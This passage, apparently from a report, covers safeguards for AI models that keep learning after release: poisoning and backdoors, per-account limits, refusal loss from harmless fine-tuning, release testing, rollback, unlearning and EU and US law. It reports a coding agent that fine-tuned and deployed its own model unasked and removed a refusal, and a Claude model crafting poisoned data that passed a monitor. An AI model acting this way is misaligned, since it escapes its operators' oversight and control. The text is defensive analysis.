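$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $i_u$ is how generously the user rates notes, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints estimated from past ratings. The term $i_n$ is the note's support that shared viewpoint doesn't explain. If only people at one end of the scale like a note, $f_u f_n$ accounts for their ratings and $i_n$ stays low. X publishes the note when $i_n$ passes a threshold, typically 0.40.

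Selvam, Baxter and colleagues showed in *Gaming Consensus* (2026) that coordinated accounts can fake this kind of agreement. An account's position on the scale depends only on how it has voted, so a group can build voting histories that make its members look like opponents, then have them all support the same note. In simulations on X's public data, fewer than ten extra ratings would have lifted up to 10.7 per cent of the lower-scoring notes over the threshold. The simulations covered only the core formula, whereas X also looks for groups of accounts that rate in concert and has added defences against this attack. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, so they had reason to look for weaknesses but also an interest in reporting that X has dealt with them.

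This kind of gate makes each fake account harder to create, because the account needs a believable history. It would be hard to adapt to the chemist's field, where users don't divide into camps over whether a safety test is necessary. It would also stop the model from learning anything that only one person knows.

### Limits per account

A provider can also cap how much each account contributes. Suppose an attack needs 250 poisoned examples, the number that installed a backdoor at every model size in Souly's pretraining experiments, and each account may contribute five examples per update. The attacker then needs 250 / 5 = 50 accounts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives a general formula for this kind of attack, from a study of a public website that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes. With $N$ for the number of actions the attack needs,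 $m$ for the limit per account, and $c$ for prices, the cost is

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+\text{fixed costs}$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. The price of an account therefore largely decides whether the limit protects anything. Many services ask only for a phone number that can receive a text message, and sellers offer such verifications in bulk. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price in the year to July 2025 was $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan. At those prices, 50 accounts would cost $5, $13 or about $247. Some verifications fail, and one large seller's worked only 21 per cent of the time on Facebook, but even that would raise the American bill only to about $62. If each account needed a $20 subscription, the attack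 would cost $1,000, which a rival drug company could easily pay.

Attackers already operate on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. If each account had contributed five examples, that network could have added 100,000 examples to a single update. The campaigns generated more than 16 million exchanges, which Anthropic traced through evidence such as IP addresses and request metadata. An attacker who needs only 250 messages leaves much less of this evidence.

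The limit also has to count the right thing:

- **Over time.** A limit of five per update lets one patient account supply 250 examples in 50 updates. At Cursor's fastest pace, that takes just over ten days.
- **After expansion.** If the provider turns each message into thirty training lines, five messages become 150 lines, and two accounts supply more than 250. Paraphrases may not work as well as separate poisoned examples, but a cautious provider would count the lines.
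- **For the likely attack.** In the *LLM Hypnosis* experiment, 100 dishonest ratings were enough, which is 20 accounts at this limit. The backdoors in *SilentCall* took about 1,000 examples, or 200 accounts.

A lower limit on each user's contribution makes an attack more expensive, but the model also learns less from its most helpful users. The leaderboard study suggests basing the limit on the behaviour of ordinary users, for example the median number of actions. It concedes that no limit would stop someone who can afford to hire many real people. The protection provided by the limits in differentially private training also weakens as an attacker adds accounts.

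### Data that passes screening

All these gates check claims, but some harmful training data makes no false claim. In an Anthropic test in October, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*) told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misbehave. The data had to get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its real training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it succeeded after enough attempts. The test deliberately favoured the attacker, and the monitor is only one of several defences Anthropic uses. Still, a provider can't treat data as safe just because a monitor found nothing wrong with it.

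A better monitor wouldn't fully solve this, because the harm can depend on what other data is in the training set. In the November experiments by Clarke and colleagues, which kept the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the share that was poisoned, the backdoor was strongest at 30 per cent and didn't appear when every example was poisoned.

Clarke's team suggests removing features that mark where data came from, such as tags or fixed templates, before mixing data from several sources. They have not tested this as a defence, but one of their experiments supports it. When they deleted the names from the prompts, the backdoor vanished in all nine versions they tried. Deleting names would be an easy precaution, but an attacker can use any unusual phrase as a trigger, and no filter could remove every such phrase.

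### Tests for damage afterwards

If a lie gets through, a provider might hope to notice the damage and undo the update. Metales and Grabenheinrich designed a test for this as their main safeguard. After every 16 claims, their program checked the model on up to 200 facts unrelated to those in the stream and restored the previous adapter if the answers had worsened more than clean training would explain.

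The test slowed learning without filtering out lies. Using a judge that was right 70 per cent of the time, the test undid 38 of about 71 groups per run. Lies made up 14.7 per cent of the claims the model learned with the test and 15.3 per cent without it. The model learned 20 per cent of the lies instead of 31 per cent, but only because it learned less of everything, and its score on new facts fell from 67 to 40 per cent.

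An update mostly disturbs the model's answers to related questions, so a test made of unrelated facts can't detect a lie about one pump. When the test detects general disturbance, which true claims also cause, it discards the whole group of claims. Questions about facts closely related to each claim might work better, but the researchers didn't try them.

Tests of a model's behaviour can also miss early signs of a problem. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples and varied how many contained deliberately wrong answers. At 5 per cent, a pattern inside the network linked to misbehaviour was already active, but tests of the model's answers found no misbehaviour. A provider that can read such patterns may detect a problem earlier than one that only tests the model's answers.

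Retraining a damaged model on good examples can hide the problem instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o that researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code until it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. After further training on 10,000 harmless examples, it passed the standard tests almost perfectly. When the researchers added instructions that resembled the original coding data, it still gave harmful answers to two of the eight test questions.

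## Testing an update before release and undoing it afterwards

Gates keep some lies and secrets out of the training data, but others get through, and even training on clean data changes answers that nobody meant to change. A provider therefore has to test the new weights before customers depend on them and be able to restore the old ones.

### Why old test results expire

A test result describes one set of weights. Before releasing a model, a company runs benchmarks and asks people to try to make it misbehave, and customers check that it works with their own software. In regulated fields, an outside body may also certify it. According to *In-Cell Learning*, losing the assurance from these checks is a bigger obstacle to updating a deployed model than the cost of computation.

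Some test results will still hold after an update. Teaching a model that Halden repairs its K40 pump in Rotterdam probably won't affect its arithmetic. But nobody can tell from the training data which answers have changed, because updates also change answers on subjects the data doesn't cover. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that providers update models under the same name, so customers may not know that their results are out of date.

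Private adapters need testing too. Test results for the frozen shared weights remain valid, but the shared weights plus an adapter are a new model, so a provider that updates 1,000 adapters every night has 1,000 new models to test each time. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for measuring and repairing lost safety, is based on the observation that the loss exists only in the fine-tuned copy. So whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure the loss, and for private adapters that is the provider, even when the customer supplied the data.

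### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on harmless everyday instructions and answers. They then sent the models harmful requests and had another model judge whether the answers were unsafe. The table also shows scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge.

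| Training on harmless examples | Llama, unsafe answers | Llama, exam | Qwen, unsafe answers | Qwen, exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| LoRA adapter, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| LoRA adapter, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

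Training all the weights on 100 examples took only 25 steps, but it also lowered Llama's exam score by 14 points, so an ordinary ability test would have stopped that update. Training the adapter on 5,000 examples lowered the score by about three points while raising unsafe answers from 6 to 45 per cent, and a provider that tested only ability might well have released that update.

A perfect safety score before the update did not keep the model safe afterwards. Guo's team first trained Llama on 256 extra refusals, after which it gave no unsafe answers. Training on the same 100 harmless examples then raised the share of unsafe answers to 85.7 per cent. With 10,000 extra refusals instead of 256, the share rose to 59.6 per cent. When the researchers screened the data and picked the harmless examples that conflicted least with the model's safety training, more than half of the answers were still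 unsafe.

The refusals were easy to restore. The damaged model still distinguished harmful requests internally, but its last layers no longer turned that distinction into a refusal. Copying the final layer's internal state from the undamaged model restored 97 per cent of its preference for refusing. Training on ten refusals repaired the damage from 100 harmless examples, and 50 repaired the damage from 5,000. A provider could finish every update with a short round of this training. It would still have to test the repaired model, because a repair can hide damage, as it did in the GPT-4o version trained on insecure code.

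The size of the loss varies between studies. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found a comparatively small loss from training on ordinary harmless data. Earlier research that Guo's team cites attributes much of the damage to aggressive training settings, which may explain the difference. Wang's team found a larger loss when training taught a model to answer harmless requests that it used to refuse, because the new readiness to answer could carry over to harmful requests. This is a problem for systems that learn from users, because users complain about needless refusals and rarely reward correct ones. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training LoRA adapters even on school mathematics substantially weakened the safety of two small models, though less than harmful data did. None of the models in these experiments has more than eight billion weights, so the percentages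 may not apply to the largest commercial models.

### A release procedure

Suppose tonight's update teaches the K40 announcement along with thousands of other lessons. A careful provider would do the following:

1. **Save the current version.** This means the weights, the settings and a record of which data went into each update.
2. **Run fixed tests.** The same questions every time cover ability, refusals of harmful requests and needless refusals of harmless ones. Cursor's benchmark run before each Composer release is a test of this kind.
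3. **Test what the model has just learned.** The questions come from tonight's data and its surroundings: the K40, the K60, other makers' pumps, and safety advice about pumps. Some should include phrases that are common in tonight's data and rare elsewhere, since a backdoor responds only to its trigger.
4. **Audit for leaks.** The provider scores its canaries on the old and new versions together.
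5. **Release to a small share of users.**
6. **Monitor.** The measures should include some that the training didn't reward, such as complaints, refusal rates and how often people repeat a question.
7. **Widen the release or restore the saved version.**

The leak audit has to come before any user can query the updated model. A provider can withdraw a rude or unhelpful model after an hour with little harm, but if the model leaks the chemist's manufacturing route, one person in the trial group can copy it in that hour and keep it after the model is withdrawn.

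Tests of rare behaviour need many answers. The disposition-drift paper gives the example of a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent. Models answer differently each time and the judge makes mistakes, so even two runs of an unchanged model can differ. A provider needs about 4,000 answers from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of telling those rates apart at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. The same researchers fine-tuned two models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. A single overall score would have missed the change, because it was concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour. Each kind of behaviour should therefore have its own score, even though this produces more false alarms.

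The small release has a similar limit. If an update causes a serious failure once in 100,000 conversations, the trial needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once. A service that handles ten million conversations a day and gives the new version to 1 per cent of them would need three days. If it produced an update every five hours, 14 newer versions would be ready by then. A provider that updates this often can't check each version for such rare failures before a full release without a much larger trial group.

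### How often sound updates fail

Suppose each test has a 5 per cent chance of failing a sound update. With 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one fails is

$$1-0.95^{20}=0.64$$

A provider that blocks an update after any failure would therefore block 64 per cent of its sound updates. With 1,752 updates a year, it would get more than 1,100 false alarms, and its staff would soon stop taking them seriously. Real tests overlap, so the true rate is somewhat lower.

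One remedy is to set the threshold at 0.25 per cent for each test, a twentieth of the original. The chance of any false alarm falls to 4.9 per cent, but the tests also miss more real damage. A test that used to detect a given loss 80 per cent of the time now detects it only 37 per cent of the time, and restoring the 80 per cent rate takes about twice as many test answers.

Repeating only the failed tests, with fresh questions, requires less testing. A sound update needs one repeat on average. It has a 5 per cent chance of failing any one test and a 0.25 per cent chance of failing it twice, so the false-alarm rate across all 20 tests is again 4.9 per cent. But a test that detects a given loss 80 per cent of the time will detect it in both rounds only 64 per cent of the time.

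Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a slow decline. *In-Cell Learning* reports how test scores changed when a model's weights were rounded again. After one such step, scores on four general tests moved by −1.3, −2.0, −1.5 and +1.3 points, each within the range of chance. But across five of these steps, every one lowered the average score, with a mean loss of 0.80 points and a standard error of 0.24. Ten losses of that size would add up to eight points without any one of them standing out. The provider should therefore also compare each new version with a fixed older one.

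Fixed tests also become less reliable with reuse. A team that adjusts its training until the update passes will gradually fit the model to the test questions, so it needs a second set that it rarely uses.

### A tested file that never changes

The method in *In-Cell Learning* keeps the shipped model file constant during training. Companies often ship models in compressed form, with each weight rounded to one of 16 values and stored as a four-bit code. Each block of weights shares one scale. Suppose neighbouring values are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. Everything between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.20, and this interval is called a cell. If training moves a weight in the running model from 0.20 to 0.23, it still rounds to 0.20, so the shipped file stays the same.

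To keep every weight inside its cell, the method calculates the running weights as

$$W=\hat W+M\odot\tanh(s\,BA^\top)$$

Here $\hat W$ holds the released weights, $M$ holds the distance from each weight to the nearer edge of its cell, and $A$ and $B$ are two thin matrices like those of a LoRA adapter. The number $s$ is fixed, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, training cannot push a weight past the edge of its cell. The new knowledge is stored in a separate file, which takes 0.1 to 0.4 GB for models with 27 to 31 billion weights, compared with about 12 GB for the released file. Deleting the small file restores the released model exactly.

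On published compressed versions of Qwen3 and Gemma, the method stored 83 to 99 per cent of a set of real facts. Each update that builds on the previous one leaves less room for the next. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, each update left 78 to 85 per cent of the room available before it, and the researchers estimate that such a file could absorb at most 2.3 to 3.4 times what the first update taught. To make room again, the operator rounds the current weights again and publishes the result as a new version. This rounding changed between 1 and 35 per cent of the stored codes.

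The claim that a released file can keep learning rests on eight linked steps. The researchers proved one, that training cannot leave the cells, and supported six with measurements. They leave open the eighth, whether an operator can renew the file without limit. In one sequence of nine renewals, the shared scales grew by a third and had not levelled off. In the six-batch runs, an 8-billion-weight model kept at least 92.8 per cent of what it had first learned from each earlier batch, but it learned only about half as much from the sixth batch as from the first.

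The model's behaviour can change even when the file doesn't, because the running model uses $W$, not $\hat W$. The researchers say that results for the released model don't transfer to the running model. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for everyday situations, the 8-billion-weight model ended 13.7 points lower. The check on the codes also gives the same result whether the new facts are true or planted.

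An ordinary adapter stored separately also leaves the released file untouched, but the cells limit how far the weights can move as well. In all 16 runs that converged and allowed the comparison, forcing an adapter's changes into the cells reduced the damage to the model's predictions on unrelated text. The current software takes twice as long to answer as the original model. The experiments tested facts, not skills, and most ran only once.

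### Who may start an update

All of these checks work only if somebody knows an update is under way. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security firm Irregular in September 2026, describes an experiment in which a coding agent started an update without being asked. The same model powered both the agent and the application the agent maintained, which translated plain requests into an invented query language called kelp. The application at first got every test query wrong.

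TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* quotes the agent's instructions. They said that users kept reporting wrong answers to kelp queries, told the agent to make sure the assistant handled those queries, and gave it full access to the command line, but didn't mention training. The agent fine-tuned the shared model and deployed the new version, which changed both the application and every future copy of the agent.

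Irregular had left the weights, training tools and deployment path accessible to the agent, so the result applies to organisations that do the same. Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had the tools and weights, and less often when there was an obvious fix in the application itself. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code hinted at training, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

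In one further test of such an update, Irregular planted six invented secrets in the data, and according to TechRadar the new model reproduced three of them: an API key, an email address and a home address. In another, Irregular first trained the model to refuse questions about certain competitors, then told the agent that the application was refusing too much. The agent wrote a program to generate the training answers instead of getting them from the model directly, and training on them removed the refusal. No attacker was involved in the fine-tuning, which fits the argument of *Your Agent May Misevolve* that agents able to change themselves can go wrong without one.

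Training a model and deploying software are both ordinary engineering tasks, and Irregular locates the danger in one agent being able to do both without separate approval. An operator can divide these powers by letting the maintenance agent propose an update but having a named person start the training run. The agent's account can't write to the location the servers load weights from, and the servers accept only files digitally signed by the release team. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the release tests, or it could make its own update pass.

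### Four ways to undo an update

An operator may need to stop bad behaviour quickly, or to remove one person's data for good. The available methods suit these purposes differently.

| Method | What it removes | What it costs | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to a saved version | Everything learned since that version | Little computing, but all later good lessons | Text that people have already extracted |
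| Retraining without the person's data | Her contribution, exactly | Repeating every update since her data first entered | Whatever others wrote about her |
| Deleting a separate adapter | Everything learned in that adapter | Almost nothing | Nothing in the weights, if the provider never merged it |
| Approximate unlearning | The model's readiness to state the information | A short training run and new tests | Often the information itself |

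Rollback is the right first response to a harmful update, as it was for GPT-4o. If a provider updates a model every five hours and discovers poisoned data after a week, it has to go back 34 versions. It can recover what the model usefully learned by repeating those updates without the bad data, provided it kept a record of what each one contained. It also has to find any text from the bad versions that ended up in later training data, or it will train the false information back into the model.

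#### Retraining

Retraining is the surest way to remove one person's data from shared weights, but it takes a lot of computation. If the data first entered halfway through a year of updates made every five hours, the provider must restore the version before that and repeat 876 updates without the data. Handling requests in batches lets the provider retrain once for many people, but the retraining must start from before the earliest person's data entered. If 100 people's data first entered at random times in the year, the earliest entry would on average fall within the first four days, so the provider would have to repeat nearly all of the year's updates.

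Live reinforcement learning makes this harder still, because Cursor-style training uses people's reactions to the current version of the model. Without the deleted data, the model might never have given the answers those people reacted to. The provider can rerun the training on the old records, but it can't collect reactions to the answers the model would have given instead.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2019) proposes dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each part and combining the models' predictions. Deleting one person's data then means retraining only the model whose part contained it. A provider could do something similar with one adapter per group of users, though each group would benefit less from the other groups' data.

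#### Removing an adapter

Deleting an adapter undoes an update only while the adapter remains separate, but keeping it separate can reduce recall. In one experiment in *In-Cell Learning*, four contributors each trained on different invented facts. Averaging their finished updates once gave a model that recalled 13.8 per cent of the facts. Three rounds of training and averaging, each starting from the merged model, raised this to 28.0 per cent with the same total computation. After those rounds, the contributions were all part of the common weights, and nobody could withdraw one without the others.

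#### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning means training the finished model further so that it stops producing certain information. A simple version maximises the model's loss on the text to forget while a second term protects its performance on other text:

$$L=-L_{\text{forget}}+\lambda L_{\text{retain}}$$

After unlearning, a model usually stops giving the information in answer to ordinary questions. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether the information was gone. They retrained a model on some of the facts it had unlearned, then asked it about others that could not be inferred from those. For facts learned in pretraining, this recovered 88 per cent of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. Their results suggest that unlearning is more robust for facts taught in a later round of fine-tuning, which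 is closer to the case of a user's data.

Compression can undo unlearning without any retraining. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined unlearning methods designed to protect a model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83 per cent after the researchers rounded the weights to four bits. These methods change each weight only slightly, so many weights round to the same stored value as before. In-Cell Learning uses the same gap between stored values to add knowledge.

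These results agree with O'Neill's finding that forgotten facts leave traces in the weights, and with Guo's experiments, in which ten examples brought back refusals that had seemed lost.

Unlearning is also an update, so it creates another pair of versions to compare. An attacker who saved the earlier weights can look for phrases whose probability fell sharply and learn what the person wanted removed. Unlearning can keep a secret out of ordinary answers while the provider prepares a retrained model, but it is a poor basis for promising that the data are gone.

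### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as after they withdraw consent. A company normally has a month to respond. The right clearly covers stored conversations, but it covers the weights only if they contain personal data, which regulators have treated as a question to be settled by evidence.

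The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, said in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that someone could extract training data about a person, and that a query would produce such data. Regulators judge this case by case and consider all the means someone could reasonably be expected to use. A provider that keeps issuing new versions would therefore be unwise to test only the latest one. If a developer has processed the data unlawfully, regulators can order remedies up to erasing the dataset or the model.

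The right to erasure would do little for the chemist because it covers personal data, such as the names and phone numbers in her chats, and her manufacturing route is a trade secret. To protect the route, her employer would have to rely on its contract with the provider or on trade-secret law.

The EU's AI Act has specific rules for systems that keep learning after sale, but only for those it classes as high-risk, such as systems for screening job applicants. Under Article 15, providers must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training, and must guard against poisoned data. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the rules, after any substantial modification. A change doesn't count as substantial if the provider planned it and included it in the original assessment and technical documentation.

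The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties from 2 August 2026 to the uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The current text of the Act gives the dates that bind providers.

The exemption for planned changes suits a hospital AI system that retrains every month on new scans from the same kind of machine. But a provider probably could not describe in advance what a model will learn from whatever its users type.

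The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. In 2022 Congress gave it the power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the agency issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024. The plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows an authorised plan can release those changes without a new application. The guidance covers changes that are identical on every device and changes adapted to a particular hospital or patient group, and the manufacturer has to specify which it intends.
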